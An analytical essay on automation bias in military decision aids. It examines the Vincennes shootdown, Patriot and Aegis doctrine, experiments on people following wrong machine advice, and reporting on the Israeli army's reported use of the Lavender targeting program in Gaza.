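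Nobody has established why the sailor reported a descent. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who expects an attack disregards information that doesn't fit. Ding describes two other explanations. The sailor may have read the shrinking distance to the aircraft as a shrinking altitude, or the computer may have given the crew accurate data about the wrong aircraft. In a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway, Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting the crew and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the old number would have seen data for an aircraft that was descending.

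The tapes contained the right altitude, but someone had to know the new track number to find it. If Dotterway is right, the crew did not simply override correct data.

The ship's report after the engagement repeated the mistake about altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, at a lower speed. He could correct the account because Aegis had recorded both the flight and the crew's button presses, whereas most Patriot batteries in 1991 ran without recorders. Data from another ship, USS Sides, supported the Aegis recordings.

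### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Kahn and colleagues write in the CSET study that Aegis worked correctly and "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft", citing a 2018 magazine article. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeat the claim, citing the CSET study, and say that the crew rejected the system's correct output. They use the case to illustrate the harm of algorithm aversion.

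The Navy's investigation found that Aegis collected accurate data consistent with an airliner, but the executive summary and the commanders' endorsements mention no output that identified the aircraft as one. Crowe wrote in his endorsement, published by the Department of Defense, that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgement.

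Crowe also argued that each piece of evidence left room for an attack:

| Evidence | What the ship's equipment registered | Why it did not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb after take-off | The aircraft was still low enough to attack |
| Position | Inside a civil air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from its centre line | Corridors covered over half the Gulf, and an attacker could use one as cover |
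| IFF | The civil code that the airport had assigned, and one brief military code | An attacker could send the same type of code as an airliner, or none |
| Radar emissions | None from the aircraft | Their absence did not show what the aircraft was |

Crowe had reasons to defend the crew, and the evidence as a whole favoured an airliner more than any single row suggests. An aircraft that climbs steadily along a civil route and sends a civil code is probably a civil aircraft. But somebody had to draw that conclusion from several readings on different displays during a gunfight.

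The label in the system was also the opposite of the one in the later papers. Crist, who was harder on the crew than Crowe was, wrote that after the sailor's announcement the crew entered the aircraft into Aegis as an F-14, which he called a "positive, authoritative identification". Anyone who then relied on the label would have been relying on a colleague's mistake.

This makes the Vincennes a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew received no advice that the aircraft was civilian. They gave too much weight to a single IFF signal, and later relied on a shouted report instead of reading the altitude themselves. The first mistake resembles automation bias, because the signal came from the ship's own equipment.

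### Army and Navy doctrine

Kahn and colleagues' 2024 comparison of how the Army used Patriot and how the Navy used Aegis is better supported. The two systems have similar modes. Operators can identify each track themselves or let the computer do it. The computer can recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire on its own at anything that meets set conditions, though a person can halt the engagement.

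The Army made automatic engagement the default because, according to its 2002 manual, crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. This was sensible for a missile attack, but in 2003 there were thousands of friendly aircraft in the sky for every missile.

Several qualified Navy sailors helped identify each track, and they could do so by hand even when the system was in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning. It told sailors who got no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to the contact, which would provide an independent check. But if time was short, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so a sailor who followed the manual and distrusted the equipment could still shoot down an airliner.

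Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can use nearly the same machine in very different ways, and that neither approach rules out accidents. The doctrine and training materials they cite support this, but are weaker evidence of how the Vincennes crew had learned to treat Aegis, because the training manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown.

The Navy preferred human judgement, but before 1988 it had apparently given the Vincennes team few chances to practise it on surprise threats. According to Ding, crews in Aegis tests at sea could often work out the direction, timing and type of the coming threats, partly because other aircraft left the area just before a test began. The Vincennes team had little experience of using the system under the kind of stress it faced in 1988. A colleague told Newsweek that one of the team's officers was uncomfortable with computers and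 stuck notes on his screen.

### Why "trust less" is not a remedy

Telling crews to trust their displays less might have helped in the Tornado case, but it would not have helped much on the Vincennes, where the consoles showed the correct altitude. Telling the Vincennes crew to trust Aegis more would not have been a good rule either, because their misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began with an IFF reading they should have doubted.

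A simple model shows why a general change in trust can do harm. Suppose a display classifies tracks as hostile or friendly and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A crew overrides a share *g* of the wrong classifications, which corrects them, and a share *f* of the right ones, which turns them into errors. The share of errors that remain is:

*e*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e*, the share without any overriding, only if *g*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

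Suppose a display misclassifies 5 of 100 cases. A crew that distrusts it and overrides one classification in five at random corrects one of the five errors but also overrides 19 of the 95 correct classifications, raising the total from 5 errors to 23. Overriding reduces errors only if the crew is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong classification as a correct one. If a check leads them to override 80 percent of the wrong classifications and 2 percent of the correct ones, about three errors remain.

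The model weights both kinds of error equally, though they are seldom equally bad. A commander who fears shooting down a friendly aircraft more than missing a missile may reasonably demand more evidence before firing. On the Vincennes, though, Rogers knew he could lose his ship by waiting. An Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate USS Stark a year earlier.

Operators make fewer errors of both kinds when they can tell a good reading from a bad one. This ability comes partly from training, which Puscas thinks should help operators calibrate their trust, and which for Patriot crews would have included practice with false alarms. It also depends on having another source of evidence to consult in the time available. The Patriot crew needed a link to other units, while the officer on the Vincennes needed only to glance at his console. Crowe recommended afterwards that someone in that officer's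 position should confirm any important report that changes the situation just as the captain is about to fire. He also thought it impossible to double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, so crews have to reserve such checks for reports that could change the decision.

Better displays can make the checks quicker. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Without an indicator of changing altitude, sailors had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis,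 had argued for an indicator of changing altitude in the mid-1970s. He told Ding that he had ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it.

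## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

Inquiries into cases such as the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns can explain how a crew went wrong, but they cannot show how often people follow wrong advice, because nobody investigates the many decisions that turn out well. In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answer in every trial and can give a machine's advice to only some participants. In one simulated flight, students with an automated aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3 percent of the same events.

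Newer experiments have tested thousands of civilians and a few hundred army cadets on recognising military aircraft. They provide good evidence that people follow wrong advice they could have checked, and some evidence that training reduces this. They provide much less evidence about people who cannot check the advice, as supervisors of autonomous weapons often cannot.

### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

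*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told them the map and gauges were always right.

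The trials contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers called it an omission error when a participant missed an unannounced event and a commission error when a participant followed a wrong instruction. They classed these as the two forms of automation bias.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka at one point puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59 percent. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although they could have seen the mistakes on the map or gauges. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and one followed none.

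The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both types. People can evidently rely heavily on a machine that they rate as mediocre, so asking operators how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they check it.

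The aid still improved the students' overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct on the 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Total | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on automation bias, with a focus on healthcare, in *Automation bias*. They likewise noted that most studies find better overall performance with decision aids, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce.

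The table allows a rough estimate of when such an aid stops being useful. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it failed. If students had relied on it equally whatever its failure rate, it would have improved the total score as long as it failed on less than about a fifth of events. This calculation counts every error as equally bad, which is fair for button presses in a simulator but not for attacks on people.

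### Recognising aircraft with advice from an AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed a much larger sample of about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail.

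Participants first had five practice rounds with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then had ten test rounds. In the five easier rounds, part of an identifying feature was out of sight and participants had 10 seconds to answer. In the five harder rounds, a whole feature was out of sight and they had 7 seconds.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

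Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it about right. They scored each participant's background in AI from their answers to questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. Participants with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance rose to 25 percent for those with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

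These percentages measure how much people relied on the AI, not whether they relied on it too much, since some of those who changed their answers were right to do so. A separate analysis provides more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. However, the fall from 25 to 16 percent depends on relatively few people at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both knowledge questions completely right.

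The researchers also found that participants changed their answers more often when they had done badly during practice and when the adviser was supposedly well tested. In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change an answer after advice from the AI. This is reasonable when a picture is missing a feature, but it means that people relied on the AI most when they were least able to tell whether it was right.

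### West Point cadets and the public

For the 2026 paper that also discusses the Vincennes, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory course on international relations and volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit.

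The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser. They counted it as automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong recommendation, and as algorithm aversion when a participant did not switch to a correct one.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as estimated for trials with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
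| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower rates are errors as a share of all trials, including those in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The higher rates come from a regression that includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The advice was wrong in about half of the trials, so leaving out the other half roughly doubles the rate. The higher rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know what will happen when the system is wrong. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

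The rates for rejecting correct advice are harder to accept. If the advice was correct in about half of the trials, both groups would have rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. The most likely explanation is that many of these participants had agreed with the AI from the start. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so a participant whose first answer was already correct may have counted as rejecting the advice.

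Kahn and colleagues' table appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, although they write that they selected trials in which it contradicted the participant. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received advice from an AI in about 45 percent of rounds. That makes about 1,580 trials, almost exactly the number in the table, without removing any in which the participant and the AI agreed. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519 trials, compared with 516 in the table.

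If this explanation is right, the experiment provides little support for the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The cadets' advantage when the advice was wrong would remain after the correction, and might even grow, because only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably started with the right answer more often.

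In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing between two possible answers. People who are guessing lose nothing on average by taking advice, even bad advice, so the public's higher rate may partly reflect difficulty with the task rather than excessive faith in AI. The cadets still did better in a regression that controlled for practice scores, which is evidence against this explanation, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

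The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of West Point's training. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in those three years many people gained experience with AI tools. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the pictures did not change and the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that the cadets' greater familiarity with AI partly reflects the later date. The cadets also differed from the public before any training, for example in having chosen a military career.

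The most important limitation for weapons is that Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their error analysis. They had a good reason. One feature was completely hidden in those rounds, so participants could not verify the answer from the picture, and the researchers could not tell a failure to check from a sensible decision to trust the adviser. But the operator of a Patriot battery who sees a missile symbol and gets no IFF reply is in a similar position to participants in the harder rounds. The error rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are for people who had the evidence in front of them, and the experiment provides no corresponding rates for people who did not.

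The experiment also did not measure omission errors. When participants received no recommendation, they gave one answer and moved on to the next picture, so nobody could miss an aircraft because the AI did not report it. The cadets may resist wrong identifications well and still overlook what the system does not report.

### How hard it is to check

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and examined how hard it was for participants to verify the advice. Human-factors researchers had mostly studied people who monitor a machine while doing something else, and had come to attribute automation bias to multitasking. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically diagnosis, where the advice was complicated to check. They suggest that designers might reduce the bias by making decisions take less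 mental effort. They acknowledge gaps in their evidence, because few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people who had no aid.

Later experiments on electronic prescribing systems, which warn clinicians about unsafe prescriptions, only partly support this idea. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both omission and commission errors, but neither more complex tasks nor interruptions made them more common. When the alerts were correct, participants made far fewer prescribing errors.

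Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people checking prescriptions spent a smaller share of their time looking at the relevant information when they had automated alerts. When the alerts were wrong, participants who checked less made more errors. The alerts seem to have reduced checking even where extra complexity made no difference.

Workload may matter more for monitoring than for diagnosis. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts and novices alike neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This fits the case of the Vincennes, whose captain was also fighting gunboats. An aid does not necessarily free up attention for checking. The students in Skitka's experiment found the simulated flight just as demanding with the aid as without it, and steered no better.

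Accurate systems can make automation bias worse, as the automation conundrum implies. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system may still cause fewer errors in total, because it gives less wrong advice.

Holding people responsible may encourage checking less than expected. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with highly automated cockpits and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Article 36 demands accountable operators, but putting a name on the approval may therefore not be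 enough to change what operators do. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared, so an operator's later account of having checked is weak evidence without a recording.

### Instructions, second operators and practice with failures

Many proposals for safer automation amount to telling people to check the machine's output. Skitka tested this approach in a second experiment with 144 students, who used the same flight simulation either alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. A third group was also told to verify everything, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the screen showed the word "Verify" with each instruction.

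Only the lesson about the two types of error significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed. Students who had this lesson followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.31 for those required to verify instructions and 3.84 for those allowed but not required to do so. The prompt on the screen had no effect, and neither did the second crew member, who was supposed to help monitor the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

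These results suggest that it may not be enough to require an operator to verify a recommendation, or to add a second person who watches the same display. But the students had much less at stake than a soldier does. A second person who looks at different evidence, such as video from another drone, might also do better than one who shares the operator's screen and workload.

Letting people experience failures is a more promising way to train them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

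All 23 participants in the analysis were warned that the diagnostic aid might fail. During training, about half also saw it miss two of ten faults, while for the others it worked perfectly. In the test, the aid diagnosed nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80 percent failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training.

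The results for a later missed fault show how quickly people can learn from a failure. By then, everyone had encountered at least one, and the figures were 22 percent for the group that had received only the warning and 18 percent for the other. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, from the same institute, also found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures had particularly strong effects on people who worked with it.

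The training did not help participants catch a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, 74 percent of participants ordered the repair it recommended, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, the same laboratory had instead shown trainees false diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had failed to announce. Training with failures apparently has to include each type of failure that operators may face.

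The participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis, probably three or four people, had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Checking therefore has to include comparing the evidence with the advice, and a record that an operator opened the right screens does not show that the operator made this comparison.

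One step in the simulation resembles kill confirmation. After each repair, the aid displayed a message that the repair had succeeded, and participants were supposed to confirm that all the readings had returned to normal. Bahner and colleagues report no measure of this step. The other experiments here also test advice about what to do or what something is, rather than a machine's report of what an action achieved. People would probably neglect this check as well, especially when the next task is waiting, but these experiments do not establish how often.

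### Professionals and language models

Evidence on serving officers is scarce. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, and recommend testing non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. They cite earlier work with military samples, by Lushenko and by Lushenko and Sparrow, which suggests that some military personnel trust AI in principle but are conservative about how the armed forces should use and oversee it. These attitudes are encouraging, but the students in Skitka's research obeyed an automated aid even though they had a low opinion of it.

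*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited physicians from several institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wanted to. One group saw suggestions without errors, and the other saw suggestions with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

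Because the researchers wrote the errors themselves, the result does not depend on how often this model was wrong. The trial had no group without advice, though, so some of the difference may come from good suggestions helping one group rather than bad ones misleading the other. The trial still shows that wrong advice can do harm even when people have had 20 hours of training and can choose whether to consult the model.

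### Whether training would help in combat

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI can calibrate officers' trust, but say they cannot prove it. Experiments by Skitka and by Bahner and colleagues strengthen their case, because the researchers compared groups that had received different training. Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, and conclude in their review that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two positions are compatible if training reduces errors without eliminating them. Skitka's best-trained group still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions.

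Arguably, none of these tests comes close to combat. Participants in the aircraft survey had one picture to look at and no other duties. The AI was wrong about half the time, and participants got no feedback during the test, so they never built up the long experience of correct reports that makes people stop checking. An officer who has received months of accurate recommendations from a targeting system might do worse than a cadet who uses an unfamiliar AI for twelve minutes.

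Combat could also make people more cautious. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes of a decision rise, and survey participants risked nothing by misidentifying a picture. Error rates in combat could therefore be higher or lower than in the survey.

The case for training is strongest where operators have the evidence and time to use it, because this is where the experiments found an effect. Operators who cannot verify a recommendation can at most match their trust to the system's record. The cadets may have been trying to do this. They changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser, AI or human, as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched members of the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

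The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the AI described as "extensively tested" was wrong about as often as the one described as still in testing, and the cadets could not discover this. Trusting the first AI more would have been sensible if its description had been reliable.

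## Lavender in Gaza: fast approval and unchecked results

Lavender is a program that the Israeli army reportedly used in the Gaza war to identify people as possible bombing targets. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they approved many of its suggestions within seconds, and that nobody checked who had died after strikes on supposed low-ranking militants. In a reply the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army denies using AI to identify militants and says its analysts must examine targets independently.

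Most of the public detail comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), journalist Yuval Abraham's April investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. The Guardian's parallel story is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024).

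### How Lavender marked people

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people who resembled them, and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described a similar program in a book published in English in 2021. He wrote that a person's score might rise, for example, for changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

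Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, tracked these people and alerted an officer when one seemed to have come home. The officer then marked the house for the air force to bomb, usually at night.

Lavender is therefore a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. People set the threshold, approved the targets and dropped the bombs.

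In earlier wars, the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army extended the home bombings to every member of Hamas's armed wing. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

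Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. described this as a peak, because the number depended on the threshold. He said the program began to suggest police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly.

### What the 10 percent error rate measures

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it was correct for 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had marked someone.

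Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. Abraham's sources did not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so this is not a count of the people it killed by mistake. The estimate also assumes that the sample's error rate applied to the whole list. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 14 percent because of chance alone, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

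Other problems probably made the true error rate higher. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, who would have resembled known militants less closely. He also said most mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The sample apparently tested whether people belonged to Hamas, not who was carrying their phones, so these mistakes may add to the 10 percent.

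The result of the sample check also depends on the definition of a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

Lavender could have produced thousands of errors even if it classified nearly everyone correctly. One of Abraham's sources used 40,000 as an illustrative number of militants in Gaza. If that number were right, Lavender would wrongly mark 3,700 people by misclassifying only about one in 600 of the other residents. Patriot had a similar problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

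### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Only B. gave the 20-second figure, but other sources also said that this was the only check officers had to make on the identity of a suspected junior militant.

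At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person.

A reviewer who hears a woman's voice can tell that a militant's phone may now be with his wife. If a man answers, the reviewer can't establish in 20 seconds whether he is the militant or his brother, whether he still belongs to Hamas, or whether his score has an innocent explanation. To find out, the reviewer would have to examine the intelligence behind the score and compare it with evidence from other sources. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

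Officers also needed to know whether the man was at home and how many civilians were with him. Some of the alerts were hours old when the bombs fell. One source described a target whom the army had located at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were inside.

Software estimated the number of civilians in a house by taking how many people had lived there before the war and reducing that number by the share of the neighbourhood that appeared to have left. If half had left, it counted a house of ten people as five. This method might give a reasonable average for a district, but it cannot show which houses people have fled to. According to one source, the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

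### After the strike

In earlier wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence carried out damage assessments after strikes on individuals. Staff listened to relatives' phone calls, for instance, to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. Sources told Abraham that, to save time, the army dropped these assessments for junior militants marked by Lavender but kept them for senior ones. For a junior target, officers received only an air force report on whether the building had blown up.

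Such a report can be accurate without showing who was inside. Three sources said they had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a family's home and later learned that the target had not been there. It is hard to estimate how often this happened, because without a follow-up the army would often not have found out.

A damage assessment would have shown whether the marked man was dead, but not necessarily whether he had been a militant. Analysts could have re-estimated Lavender's error rate by investigating whether a random sample of the dead had been militants. Abraham's sources mention no such follow-up, so the army may have kept relying on the sample from the second week of the war even as the threshold changed.

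The army told The Guardian that commanders judge whether a strike is proportionate on the basis of the information they have beforehand, "and naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight". This is a fair way to judge a single decision, but commanders still need the results to plan later strikes.

Later casualty figures do not show how often Lavender marked the wrong person. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites an August 2025 Guardian report that the Israeli military's own data implied that 83 percent of the dead in Gaza were civilians, or about five civilians for every militant. That ratio could arise even if Lavender never marked the wrong person, because two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target.

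### The army's denial and later reporting

The army told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham obtained on video. The head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

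The dispute over independent examination is harder to settle because the army's account of what its directives require and B.'s account of what he did could both be true.

In December 2024, The Washington Post published *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems. They said analysts could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet suggestions from Lavender and the Gospel, a related program. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support each Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war.

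But a soldier told The Washington Post that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. This person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said the problem was that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

Kahn and colleagues rely on this article in their 2026 paper on West Point cadets. In a footnote, they write that the initial reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The article shows that many reviews took much longer than B.'s, but it doesn't dispute his figure. It also describes a check of only the target's sex, which closely matches his account, though the two outlets may have shared some sources. The footnote's claim about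 commanders has better support.

It is also unclear how long the fastest reviews continued. An officer, E., told Abraham the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Other sources said the army didn't approve the wholesale use of Lavender's lists until about two weeks into the war. In +972 Magazine's late 2025 podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that for many months the only check was of the target's sex.

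Abraham also said in the podcast that Microsoft had confirmed another of his stories, about Unit 8200 storing Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers, and had cut off the unit's access. This makes his reporting on the unit more credible, but it is not evidence of how long reviews took.

According to Noon Post, The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 had also built a language model similar to ChatGPT, trained on Palestinians' texts and recorded speech. Such a model could perhaps give a reviewer a readable summary of the evidence against someone within seconds. Küsters and Conradie warn that language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose, which makes the errors harder to notice. The reviewer would still need the original calls to check the summary.

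### Over-trust or policy

The officers may have approved targets quickly because of automation bias, or over-trust in the program. Or commanders may have known that Lavender made mistakes and accepted them for the sake of speed. In that case, an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds was following procedure, whether or not he trusted the program. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish human error from procedures that instruct operators to follow an algorithm without thinking critically.

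Much of the testimony supports the second explanation. According to Abraham's sources, the army measured the error rate before it approved the lists, and one source said "mistakes were treated statistically". B. said his superiors shouted at officers to produce more targets. The army's tolerance for civilian deaths also predates its wholesale use of Lavender. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the day of the attack, the army's leaders loosened its rules to let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike.

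One intelligence source defended the quick approvals by saying that there is no time in war to build a case against every target. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's targeting centre early in the war, which allows a rough test of this argument:

| Review per person | Total for 37,000 people | Share for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
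| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | 62 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

The real burden would have been heavier, because the soldiers had other work and not all of them vetted people. Five hours per person was probably not feasible. But half an hour might have been possible if the army had accepted a delay of a few weeks, so 20 seconds looks more like a choice than a necessity.

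There is also some evidence of over-trust. B. said that officers made more checks at first, but dropped the extra ones after they saw that Lavender was usually right. He told Abraham that Lavender had "proven itself", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The troops who attacked without any corroboration may have broken the army's own rule, although their commanders may have allowed it.

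Commanders can over-trust a program too. They may accept a 10 percent error rate as a matter of policy, but they are mistaken about the program if they assume the rate stays at 10 percent after lowering the threshold. Senior commanders were poorly placed to notice such mistakes. A former senior official told The Washington Post that the reports these commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source.

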